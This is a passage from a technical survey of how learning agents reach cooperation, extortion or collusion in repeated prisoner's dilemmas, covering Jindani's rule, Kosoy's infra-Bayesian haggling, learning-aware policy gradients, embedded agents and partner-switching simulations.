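The exploited player chooses between single actions, so it can't respond to what its partner does. Players who choose between strategies for the repeated game can protect themselves. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) extend their signalling method so that an agent signals that it is content only if its strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, or within some tolerance of one. If the players in the running game choose between single actions and tolerate no loss, only mutual defection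 passes this test. If they choose between strategies that depend on the last round, and γ is at least 1/2, mutual grim trigger also passes and has the larger total payoff.

Jindani's rule, published in 2022, needs no signals. It applies to two players who see each other's actions, and neither has to know the other's payoffs. Each player has a strategy and a model of the other's strategy. Both depend on the last m rounds and include a little random noise. From time to time, a player tests its model by recording n rounds and comparing what the other did after each m-round history with what the model predicted. If the difference is too large after any history, the player adopts a new model and a new strategy, usually one close to a best response.

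A player may also drop a model that has passed the test. It does so with probability ε^f(v), where v is its average payoff during the test and f is an increasing function, so a player who is doing well rarely drops its model. Belief lock-in is temporary under this rule, because even two players whose pessimistic models fit everything they see will eventually try something else. The lower their payoffs, the sooner they will do so.

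Jindani proves that the players spend nearly all their time close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium with Pareto-optimal average payoffs if they are patient enough, have long enough memories and test on large enough samples, and if noise and experimentation are rare enough. The equilibrium gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. Its average payoffs are at the Pareto-optimal point where f takes the same value for both players, if such a point exists.

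If f is the payoff itself, the rule selects the maxmin solution, which makes the smaller of the two payoffs as large as possible. If each player first divides its payoff by the most it could get while the other still receives its minimax payoff, the rule selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which both get the same fraction of their best possible result. The running game is symmetric, so both versions give each player 2. In the variant with T = 5, both versions give each player 2.5, which the players can reach by taking turns. The content and discontent rule, over the long run, gives one of them nothing in most rounds of that variant.

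The versions give different results when the players' payoffs are asymmetric. In Jindani's example, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A player who cooperates alone gets −1. Player 1 gets 5 for defecting alone, while player 2 gets 3. The maxmin solution is (2, 2). If neither player can get less than 0, the most player 1 can get is 4 and the most player 2 can get is 8/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player 60% of that maximum, which is (2.4, 1.6).

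In the second version, the players don't stay at (2, 2) because the less satisfied player determines how long an arrangement lasts, and Player 1 is less satisfied there than either player is at (2.4, 1.6). At (2, 2), Player 1 has half of its maximum and drops a good model with probability ε^0.5, while Player 2 has three quarters of its maximum and does so with probability ε^0.75. At (2.4, 1.6), the probability is ε^0.6 for both. With ε = 0.00000001, tests break up the arrangement at (2, 2) about three times as often as at (2.4, 1.6), and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

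Noise also rules out unforgiving strategies. As among Q-learners, stray moves leave two grim-trigger players in mutual defection nearly all the time. They earn little more than 1 each in the running game, so they keep experimenting until they find something better. Win-stay, lose-shift forgives quickly but is not an equilibrium of this game. At γ = 0.9, a strategy with two rounds of memory can be both forgiving and an equilibrium. After a one-sided defection, both players defect for two rounds and then cooperate again.

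The drawback is again time. With a memory of only two rounds, there are 16 possible recent histories, so each player has 65,536 deterministic strategies. The theorem is about long-run shares of time and sets no limit on how long the players take to find a good pair of strategies. It also assumes that both players follow the rule, and a player can again gain by being hard to please. In Wang and Wu's extension to more players and noisy observations, a player whose f gives lower values explores more, which can steer the group towards equilibria with a higher payoff for that player. The partner of such a player still has some protection, because it is already close to doing as well as it can against that player's strategy.

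Wang and Wu also show that such learning can be efficient for the players but harmful to everyone else. They apply their rule to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe output accurately enough, then in every stochastically stable state the least profitable firm earns more than the least profitable firm would under ordinary competition. With identical firms, profits can get arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. The firms are not programmed to collude, but they keep revising their strategies until every firm is satisfied, and the rule does not consider whether customers are satisfied.

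## Agents that lower their demands until their hypotheses hold

Most payoff-based rules ignore what the other players are like, but Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a rule for agents that form hypotheses about each other. Each agent acts on its most favourable hypothesis until the other's behaviour contradicts it, then moves on to the next most favourable. Like people haggling over a price, two such agents start with demands that are too high to satisfy together and lower them until they are compatible. The forum post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, written with Kosoy's guidance, develops the idea for repeated games and argues that it usually leads two players to a Pareto-optimal outcome.

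### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the partner might do. If the partner is as complex as the learner, its true behaviour will usually be missing from the learner's prior, which is the grain-of-truth problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis limits what can happen and assigns no probabilities within those limits. In the running game, one such hypothesis is "after I cooperate, my partner cooperates in the next round". It leaves open what the partner does after the agent defects. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both fit this hypothesis, as do countless strategies that the agent could never describe in full.

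Without probabilities, the agent can't calculate an expected payoff, so it plans for the worst case. The value of a hypothesis is the highest payoff per round the agent can guarantee, however the things the hypothesis leaves open turn out. For a very patient agent, the hypothesis above has a value of 2, which the agent can guarantee by always cooperating. Alternating between cooperating and defecting would guarantee only 1.5.

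The post represents each hypothesis as a small finite-state machine. For every state and every action of the agent, the machine lists the moves the others might make and the state that follows. Because a move is either on the list or not, the agent always knows whether a hypothesis has failed. This simplification excludes random behaviour, so no hypothesis of this type describes a partner who defects at random in 10% of rounds. The closest is a partner who cooperates nine times, defects once and then repeats the pattern.

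Every agent also has a hypothesis called ⊤ ("top"), which allows the other agents to do anything. Nothing can contradict ⊤, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. In the running example, its value is 1, the minimax payoff, and an agent that acts on it defects forever.

### The haggling rule

Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a prior over them. Different agents can have different sets and different priors. The agent then repeats these steps:

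1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them at random, with probabilities in proportion to the prior.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, then return to step 1.

The agent's demand is the value of its current hypothesis. It can only fall, because the agent discards hypotheses and never adds any. The aspiration level in Crandall and Goodrich's S-Algorithm also starts high and falls, but it drops after every payoff that falls short of it. A haggler lowers its demand only when every hypothesis with a higher value has failed.

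This optimism removes one source of belief lock-in. At γ = 0.9, the Bayesian agent that gave a 5% probability to its partner being responsive rather than stubborn never tested that hypothesis. A haggler with the same two hypotheses tests the responsive one immediately, because for a patient player it has a value near 2, while the stubborn one has a value of 1. The haggler uses its prior only to break ties, so the 5% probability doesn't affect which hypothesis it tests first.

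Testing a favourable hypothesis can do permanent damage, however. A haggler that meets a grim-trigger player will first suppose that its partner always cooperates, and will defect. From then on it can't get more than 1 in any round. The rule therefore uses only resettable hypotheses, in which the agent can get back to the starting state whatever it has done. Tit-for-tat is resettable because one cooperative move restores its cooperation, but grim trigger isn't, so a haggler can't consider it as a hypothesis. This restriction keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't protect a haggler whose actual partner plays grim trigger.

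### The guarantee for a single agent

The main theorem about the rule in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* gives a lower bound on the agent's payoff. If the others' real behaviour fits a hypothesis with positive weight in the agent's prior, then as γ goes to 1, the agent's payoff per round reaches at least the value of that hypothesis. With suitable hypotheses, a haggler therefore gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator, 2 from a tit-for-tat player and 1 from a permanent defector.

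The true hypothesis never fails, so the agent never acts on a hypothesis with a lower value than the true one. The proof then shows that the agent loses little by acting on a false hypothesis. It divides the rounds in which the agent follows such a hypothesis into cycles, which begin and end in the same state of the machine, and leftover rounds. Over a full cycle, the agent must earn roughly the hypothesis's value. If it earned less, the others could repeat the same moves forever without contradicting the hypothesis, so the hypothesis would have had a lower value. Serious losses can therefore occur only in the leftover rounds, which are few if the machine has few states, and in the round in which the hypothesis fails.

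With |H| hypotheses of at most N states each, and a gap of R between the highest and lowest payoffs, the agent's payoff falls short of the true hypothesis's value by at most

3(1 − γ) · |H| · N² · R.

In the running game, R is 3, so the bound for 1,000 hypotheses with ten states each is 900,000 × (1 − γ). For the bound to fall below 0.1, the agent must be patient enough that 1/(1 − γ) is more than nine million rounds. This is a worst case, and most false hypotheses should cause far smaller losses.

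A second proposition extends the guarantee to the infinite class of all such machines. The agent works from a list of the machines and considers more of it as γ approaches 1, so it follows a different policy for each γ. The post leaves open whether a single policy could work for every γ. Such a policy would be close to Kosoy's ideal of an algorithm that doesn't take γ as an input, but the agent would have to keep adding hypotheses during play. Even after settling on a good outcome, it would sometimes deviate to try for more, and each attempt could refute a hypothesis its partner was relying on.

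Neither proposition guarantees much when two hagglers meet. Each reacts to the other in complicated ways, and the only hypothesis certain to fit is ⊤. The proven guarantee is then 1 per round, the same as they would get from mutual defection. Arguments that they do better depend on conjectures.

### Passwords

Two hagglers who are both willing to cooperate still have to start at the same time. If Row cooperates one round too early, Column's defection refutes the hypothesis Row was acting on, and Row can never use it again. If Row had only one hypothesis under which both cooperate, a single badly timed attempt would end its chance of mutual cooperation.

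Password hypotheses give the agent many attempts. Each has the form "once I have played this sequence of moves, my partner will follow this cycle as long as I do my part". The partner may do anything while the agent enters the password. If the agent makes a wrong move or later departs from the cycle, it has to enter the password again, so these hypotheses are resettable. The agent and its partner have not agreed on a password in advance, so the agent works through a stock of them.

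In the following example, both agents have already lowered their demands to 2 and expect steady mutual cooperation after the password. Row begins with the password DD and Column with DDD. For simplicity, each new password starts from its first move.

| Round | Row | Column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | Both are entering passwords |
| 2 | D | D | Row completes DD |
| 3 | C | D | Row expected cooperation and drops its hypothesis; Column completes DDD |
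| 4 | D | C | Row has started on DCD; Column expected cooperation and drops its hypothesis |
| 5 | C | D | Column starts on DD |
| 6 | D | D | Both complete their passwords |
| 7 onwards | C | C | Both hypotheses hold |

The two successful passwords differ, and only the timing matters. According to Row's hypothesis, entering DCD made Column cooperate, but Column was entering a password of its own. Neither agent will discover its mistake, because each has already refuted every hypothesis in its set that has a value above 2 and so has no reason to deviate. Belief lock-in sustains cooperation here, as it did for many grim-trigger players in the laboratory.

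The post conjectures that this process leads agents to the Pareto-optimal outcome in any game that has only one, such as a stag hunt. For agents whose hypotheses have at most N states, the probability of reaching that outcome should approach 1 as N grows, provided that passwords keep at least a fixed share α of the prior weight and vary enough in length.

The supporting argument is that the agents have far more passwords than they are likely to need. A failing hypothesis usually lasts for around N rounds or more, so each agent tries a new password about once every N/α rounds. Within a stretch of that length, the round in which an agent completes its password is more or less random, and the agents succeed if they all complete one in the same round. With N = 30 and α = 0.1, each stretch has 300 rounds, which gives two agents 90,000 combinations of completion times. Each agent has more than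 a billion passwords of length 30, so the agents can expect to complete passwords in the same round long before they run out. The number of passwords doubles each time N rises by 1, while the number of combinations grows far more slowly.

This argument is a sketch and is loose in places. For any γ below 1, longer passwords have slightly lower values because the agent assumes the worst about the rounds in which it enters them, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would use up the highest-valued passwords first instead of drawing freely from the whole stock. The stock also has to be enormous. With a billion hypotheses of 30 states each, the bound from the first proposition falls below 0.1 only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 81 trillion rounds.

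### Haggling in the running game

The running game has several Pareto-optimal outcomes, so the agents must also settle on one. Each begins with the hypothesis that it will defect while the other cooperates, which has a value of 3. Both therefore defect, and both hypotheses fail at once. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, which also fail. One example is a ten-round cycle with a value of 2.9, in which the agent exploits its partner nine times and both cooperate once.

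If Row demands x and Column demands y, the diamond of feasible payoffs allows both demands only when

x + 2y ≤ 6 and 2x + y ≤ 6.

Demands of 2 and 2 just satisfy both conditions, as do demands of 1 and 2.5. If the agents' demands don't satisfy both conditions, at least one of their hypotheses must eventually fail.

How fast an agent concedes depends on how many ambitious hypotheses it has, because it has to refute all of them before it demands less. The example in the table shows where two agents' demands first become compatible if both start at 3 and fall at steady rates.

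| Row's rate of concession, compared with Column's | First compatible demands (Row, Column) |
|---|---|
| The same | 2, 2 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5, 2.25 |
| Four times as fast | 1, 2.5 |
| More than four times as fast | None before Row's demand reaches 1 |

At (1.5, 2.25), both agents cooperate in three quarters of the rounds, and Column exploits Row in the rest. Whether they reach this split or an equal one depends entirely on the sets of hypotheses they start with. As with the content and discontent rule, being hard to satisfy is an advantage, so a designer could get Column a higher payoff by giving it a larger number of ambitious hypotheses.

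Column can also keep its demand high for too long. Once Row's demand has fallen to 1, Row may draw ⊤. It might instead draw a password hypothesis in which Column exploits it every other round, and the agents could then settle at (1, 2.5). According to the post, (1, 1) is more likely, because ⊤ can't fail and its simplicity gives it a high prior weight. If ⊤ has a third of the weight among Row's hypotheses with a value of 1, the chance that Row draws ten others first is below 2%. Once Row draws ⊤, it defects forever. Column then refutes its hypotheses with values above 1, one after another, until it too demands 1 and defects.

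Similar agents can also end in mutual defection if they use up their passwords for mutual cooperation before they happen to complete two together. By the time their demands fall to 2, they may have accidentally refuted many of these passwords while pursuing higher demands. The post suggests adding looser versions of the passwords, which allow small departures from the final cycle as long as the value stays the same.

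Unlike a pessimistic Bayesian, a haggler trapped in this way has tested its optimistic hypotheses. But it tested each one only once, while its partner was running tests of its own. If a password failed because Column was one round late, the haggler still treats it as refuted, even if Column would now respond.

Mistakes would make this outcome almost inevitable. When Row defects by accident during mutual cooperation, Column must discard the hypothesis it was following. If both players err in 1% of rounds, such an accident happens about once every 50 rounds of cooperation. Each recovery needs new hypotheses, and a finite supply will eventually run out. The rule therefore needs error-free play. The post lists extending it to hypotheses with random behaviour as an open problem. An agent would then need a statistical test to decide when a hypothesis has failed.

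For two-player games in general, the post conjectures that play settles into a repeating cycle of one of two types. Either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, or one agent plays its minimax strategy and gets its minimax payoff while the other plays a best response. Mutual defection in the running game is of the second type.

The minimax case can still turn out well in other games. In the post's version of battle of the sexes, two friends prefer different pubs but would both rather be together than apart. If one always goes to their favourite pub, the other will follow, and both do better than if each had insisted on their own favourite. According to the post, the friends are more likely to divide their evenings between the two pubs, which requires their cycles to be in step and their passwords to end at the same time. Timing also matters in the variant of the running game with T = 5.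 A haggler can learn to take turns there and average 2.5, which the S-Algorithm generally can't, but if the agents are one round out of step, both will try to exploit in the same round. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may help by making agents more likely to try simple arrangements early.

### Three or more players

With more than two players, some of them can reach an agreement that leaves the others out. Suppose a group can secure its members' current demands whatever everyone else does. Once its members happen to act on matching hypotheses, nothing the outsiders do can contradict those hypotheses, so the group never changes its behaviour again. The post calls such a group a coalition. The outsiders can then only bargain over what remains.

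In the post's first example, three players divide a cake, and each names one other player as a partner. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 of the cake each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets 1/3. All three begin by demanding 5/12 and continue until two of them name each other. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, since any other would give at least one of the pair less. But each player had a two-in-three chance of being in the pair, so its expected share at the start was 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28. Each would have been sure of 1/3, or about 0.33, if no two players had named each other.

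In the second example, the players can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. Alice, Bob and Charlie, in that order, each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), all three get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets 0, whatever Charlie asked for. In every other case, nobody gets anything. The players start by asking for 3 and get nothing. If they lower their demands at a similar pace, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, so the payoffs are (2, 2, 0). Each player would have received one more under (3, 3, 1), but Charlie would have had to drop to 1 while the other two still demanded 3.

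Kosoy calls the resting points of this process haggling equilibria. The players lock in one coalition at a time until everyone belongs to one. Each coalition must be able to guarantee its payoffs given what the earlier coalitions have locked in, and no group within it could have guaranteed all of its own members more at that stage. These guarantees must hold even if outsiders time their moves to match the coalition's, because hagglers follow fixed cycles that others can anticipate.

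In the running game, the definition rules out most of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. If the two players form one coalition, their average payoffs must lie on the two Pareto-optimal edges between (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1). Otherwise, they could guarantee more for both of them, or one could do better alone. If they lock in separately, the first can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting, and the second can then do no better than to defect too. The haggling equilibria therefore give only the payoffs on those two edges and at (1, 1), while the folk theorem also allows everything in between.

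In the cake game, the equal division is not a haggling equilibrium, because any two players can guarantee themselves 5/12 each. In the game among Alice, Bob and Charlie, both (2, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 1) are haggling equilibria. An efficient equilibrium exists in this game, but the players miss it because of the order in which they concede. Kosoy reports that a Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium always exists for two players, but doesn't know whether one always exists for more.

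### A new partner every round

Lock-in requires partners who stay together. In a population game, each player meets someone new every round. If players know nothing about each other's past, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the running game. Tit-for-tat no longer punishes a permanent defector, because each new partner has not yet seen it defect.

Kosoy has also proposed a version called a mortal population game. After each round, each player dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer with no experience takes its place. Players add up their payoffs without a discount factor, because the risk of death has the same effect. Over time, the population approaches a fixed mix of ages, in which a share (1 − γ)γ^k of the players have played k rounds. With γ = 0.99, 1% are newcomers and about 37% have played at least 100 rounds.

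A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for any learning rule, some distribution of experiences reproduces itself from one round to the next. In a population with that distribution, a player's successive partners behave like independent draws from the same distribution. A very simple learner can respond well to such partners, such as one that expects the next partner to act like a randomly chosen past partner. As γ goes to 1, play at the fixed point therefore becomes a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. The result doesn't require a grain of truth about other learners, because each player only has to learn an average. It is an open question in general whether a population that starts elsewhere will move towards a fixed point, though Kosoy argues that it will in two-player zero-sum games, given suitable priors.

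In the running game, this again leads to mutual defection. Cooperation becomes possible if each player can see its new partner's history, because it can then defect against anyone who defected on their previous partner. But *Infra-Bayesian haggling* acknowledges that reaching Pareto optimality in this setting needs a new idea. Two hagglers who complete their passwords together will part after one round. If agents die and are replaced, there are also always newcomers who still demand 3, and a single defection by one of them refutes any hypothesis under which everyone cooperates. The post suggests hypotheses under which a certain share of the population cooperates, with versions for progressively higher shares, but does not develop them.

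### Gaps and later work

In a review under *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy, who disclosed having guided the work, judged the idea novel and potentially important but the argument "pretty informal", without even a rigorous conjecture yet. The post's conjectures do rely on phrases such as passwords whose lengths are "varying enough". *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also describes as a weakness its requirement that all the agents use the same optimistic type of algorithm, and expresses hope that a more general condition could replace it. Kosoy sees two ways to complete the theory. One is to treat convergence to a haggling equilibrium as a goal in itself and look for algorithms that achieve it efficiently. The other is to show that this convergence follows from standards one would set for a single learner anyway.

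Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjectures since. The topic is still on the agenda of Kosoy's research group, CORAL. Kosoy's funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists applying infra-Bayesian methods to multi-agent problems among the group's main areas of work.

The published progress concerns single learners. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) took a general theory of how quickly learners can reduce their regret and extended it to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) then looked for cases where a computer could do such learning in a reasonable time. In its setting, a learner chooses an option in every round, and an adversary chooses how the outcome is distributed, within limits set by a hypothesis the learner doesn't know. The learner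 tries to earn as much as it could guarantee itself if it knew those limits.

When the limits are linear equations for the average outcome, and under some further conditions, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore about halves the average shortfall. The resemblance to haggling is easier to see in a simpler, slower version. The learner keeps a cautious estimate of what the adversary can do and enlarges it only when observations require it. In each block of rounds, the learner usually plays the option with the best worst case under that estimate, which makes it optimistic in the same sense as a haggler. Unlike the haggling rule, it can also handle random outcomes, because it averages over each block. It may never discover some of the adversary's options, but only because the adversary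 doesn't use them.

The algorithm has little room for extension. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists for them. The guarantee also covers one learner facing an adversary but not two such learners facing each other, and the paper describes the grain-of-truth problem between learners as still open.

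## Learners that take each other's learning into account

Most of the learners described so far treat a partner as a source of payoffs or as a strategy to discover. If the partner is also learning, an agent's current moves affect how the partner plays later, and the agent can plan for this. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that developers who treat the world as a fixed source of feedback are unlikely to produce cooperative agents, however capable, because deploying such agents changes the conditions they learned from.

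### What a plain policy gradient misses

A policy gradient method describes a policy by a set of adjustable numbers and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that raises the agent's expected payoff. Suppose two very patient players in the running game use simple policies. Row cooperates with probability r if Column cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Column cooperates with probability y in every round. Row therefore cooperates in a share ry of rounds, and the average payoffs are

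Row: 1 + 2y − ry,

Column: 1 + 2ry − y.

A plain gradient holds y fixed, so Row's payoff changes with r at the rate −y, and Row learns to stop rewarding Column's cooperation. But r also determines what Column learns. Column's payoff changes with y at the rate 2r − 1, so Column learns to cooperate more if r is above 1/2 and less if it is below.

A learning-aware gradient takes this into account. If Column adjusts its policy with step size α, its new rate of cooperation is y′ = y + α(2r − 1). Row's payoff after that step changes with r at the rate

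−y′ + 2α(2 − r).

The added term is the effect of r on Column's learning, 2α, multiplied by Row's gain from Column's cooperation, 2 − r. With y = 0.1, r = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the plain gradient is −0.1, so the plain learner rewards cooperation less. The learning-aware gradient is +0.16, which leads the learning-aware learner to reward cooperation more.

In a single round the added term would be zero, because Column gains exactly 1 by defecting whatever Row does.

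An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can still act selfishly. If Row keeps r at 0.6, Column eventually learns to cooperate in every round, and the payoffs are 2.4 for Row and 1.2 for Column. With r barely above 1/2, Row gets almost 2.5 and Column barely more than 1. Game theorists call such a policy extortion because it makes cooperation Column's best reply while Row keeps most of the gains. The outcome is Pareto-optimal but very uneven.

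### Training against a mixture of learners

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, train agents to influence partners who learn by trial and error. A naive agent observes only the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent observes a history that spans many games, including how its partner's behavior changes, and updates its own policy only at the end of the series. It requires no access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

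When a naive agent plays a batch of B games in parallel and learns from all of them together, a move in one game influences the agent's later play in all B games, but only by about 1/B. The paper's algorithm, COALA-PG, therefore credits each move with the payoffs from later games, averaged over the batch, plus the payoffs from the rest of the current game, divided by B. It then adds up the contributions of all the moves. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game too much weight, which hides each move's effect on the partner's learning.

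The researchers first studied policies with one round of memory, whose gradients they could calculate exactly. Each payoff was 1 less than in the running game. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when they started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then played each other, both became cooperative.

In the running game, suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.7 after the other cooperates and 0.1 after the other defects. Each then cooperates in a quarter of rounds and earns an average of 1.25 per round. One more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round, but it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.6, which adds 1.2 to the player's expected payoff. Both players therefore gain by cooperating more, and as they do, their payoffs rise towards 2.

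Cooperation also emerged when naive and learning-aware agents trained together from the start. Playing against naive agents led the learning-aware agents to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against each other then led them to cooperate. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of them updated its policy during a series of games, so they never saw how their moves affected what a partner learned.

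Meulemans and colleagues use the same explanation for an older algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), with which two copies can learn to cooperate without any naive partners. LOLA simulates steps of naive learning from the partner's current policy. When it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, so the agent learns both to influence a learner and to respond to another extortionist. With many steps, the resemblance fades, the agents try to extort each other, and their payoffs fall.

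The results also held for neural networks that had to infer from the history of play what kind of partner they faced. Networks trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group extorted naive agents and cooperated with each other. They failed to cooperate when trained with M-FOS instead, or when the group had no naive agents. In a more complex game, two players harvested apples that grew faster when someone cleaned a nearby river, and each could temporarily freeze the other. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained by other methods.

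This route to cooperation requires naive learners, who do most of the cleaning and get a smaller share of the gains. An experimenter can supply them during training, but independent designers have no obvious reason to.

### Inferring the partner during a game

A sequence model, such as a language model, is a network that predicts what comes next from everything before it. It can adapt to a new partner during a game without changing its weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use this ability to replace the separate naive learners.

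Their agents play 100-round games, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy with one round of memory. They aren't told which kind of partner they have, so to do well against the fixed strategies, they have to identify the partner from its moves and switch to a best response. But adapting this way leaves an agent open to influence. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortionists trained together, they moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work.

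Agents trained on the full mixture reached cooperation with both learning algorithms tested. In two control experiments, agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learning agent and when the researchers told them at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that already knows who its partner is has no need to learn from the partner's moves, so the partner can't use those moves to influence it.

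The experiment used small networks, a single dilemma and fixed strategies drawn evenly from all those with one round of memory. Real agents meet a messier mix of strategies, and it is uncertain how much variety they would need.

### Agents that predict their own actions

LOLA is inconsistent because each agent assumes its partner is a naive learner, when the partner is making the same assumption about it. The embedded agents discussed earlier, which Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid this by using a single model to predict their own actions and everyone else's.

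An agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose that, in one round of the running game, Row expects Column to cooperate with probability p if Row cooperates and with probability q if Row defects. Row's expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting, so Row cooperates if p − q is above 1/2. If the players are identical copies, p is 1 and q is 0, and both cooperate. In standard game theory, p and q are equal because Row's choice has no causal effect on Column's, so Row defects.

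The paper proposes two alternatives to Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. An embedded equilibrium instead uses the true similarities between the agents. If the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, they eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

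The paper also argues that an agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses would naturally expect other agents to be similar to it, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones. To meet the grain-of-truth condition, the paper constructs an idealised predictor that can make consistent predictions about programs that use the same predictor.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measure similarity by b, the probability that the other player would switch strategy along with you. If both players in the running game are cooperating, a player who switches to defection expects 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b, which is less than the 2 from continuing to cooperate when b is above 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than the 1 from continuing to defect, also when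 b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/2. At b = 0, this kind of equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium.

### Selfish and fairness-minded learning

All of these agents maximise only their own payoffs, and small changes in how they train determine whether they cooperate or defect. A designer can change the agents' objectives instead of relying on the right mixture of partners.

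A common proposal, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, is to subtract a penalty for unequal payoffs from a learner's own payoff. Suppose a learner in the running game loses b points for every point by which it is ahead of its partner. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 3 − 3b, so a learner with b above 1/3 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Defection is still the best reply to defection, because mutual defection gives equal payoffs and so incurs no penalty. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but cooperation is better for both learners. With b = 0.5, the learner cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate more than two thirds of the time.

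In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added penalties for inequity to the rewards of deep reinforcement learners. The agents cooperated more in several games where the benefits of cooperating arrive late. The penalty works partly by giving an agent an immediate training signal that something is wrong. Unlike Pareto optimality, it requires agents to know each other's payoffs and measure them on a common scale.

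### When each learner aims at a different optimum

Learners that aim for fair outcomes can still disagree about what is fair. In Jindani's asymmetric dilemma, suppose player 1 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (2.4, 1.6), and player 2 insists on the maxmin solution, (2, 2). As with the rival grim-trigger plans described earlier, each treats the other's play as a violation, and if neither gives way, both get 0.

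*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem. Researchers usually test learning algorithms on dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. The paper found that in games with several cooperative outcomes, such algorithms often fail to cooperate when the players follow different norms. It then introduced norm-adaptive policies, which can switch between norms, and found that they cooperated significantly more. But flexibility makes a player easier to exploit, because if player 2 will accept either solution, player 1 can insist on 2.4. If neither player gives way, both get 0 again.

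In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for a way to limit the damage from bad outcomes in games where each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. A program can include a renegotiation step. If both programs include this step and would otherwise produce a bad outcome for both players, they move to an outcome that is better for both.

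Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, the paper proves that each player prefers a program that renegotiates. Each is also willing to accept any improvement that gives it no more than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, so each ends up with at least that payoff. The players don't have to agree beforehand on which improvement to make. In a battle of the sexes whose efficient outcomes are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both players get at least 3.

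The paper also proves that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this. In the running game, the guarantee doesn't improve on mutual defection, because a player's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is no higher than the 1 it gets when both defect.

### Leaving a bad partner

Agents with many potential partners can walk away instead of bargaining or punishing, but this also lets a defector exploit one partner, leave and exploit the next. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) simulates this with 20 Q-learning agents who know nothing about a new partner's past. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After every round, either player can end the partnership, and both then get a new partner at random from those available.

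The agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner and to stay with that partner anyway. Russell and colleagues call this opening defection a hazing period. From the second round on, most agents cooperated, either unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat, and many left a partner who defected. When agents were rematched at random and could not choose to leave or stay, they quickly learned to defect.

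Hazing makes it less profitable to move from partner to partner. If everyone cooperated with new partners immediately, a defector who changed partners every round would get 5 each time. With one round of hazing, the defector gets 1 from a new partner, then 5, before starting again with someone else, for an average of 3. A loyal cooperator also gets 3 in every round after the first. The defector should do slightly worse in practice, because steady pairs aren't looking for partners, so a larger share of those who are looking are defectors.

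Each partnership loses one round to mutual defection, which matters little if partnerships last. Cooperative strategies became dominant in the later rounds of partnerships only after about 100,000 training episodes, and behaviour stabilised after about a million.

### Language-model agents in dilemmas

Language models are sequence models that people already use to act on their behalf. Their training data includes a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so their behaviour may reflect that text as well as what they infer about a partner.

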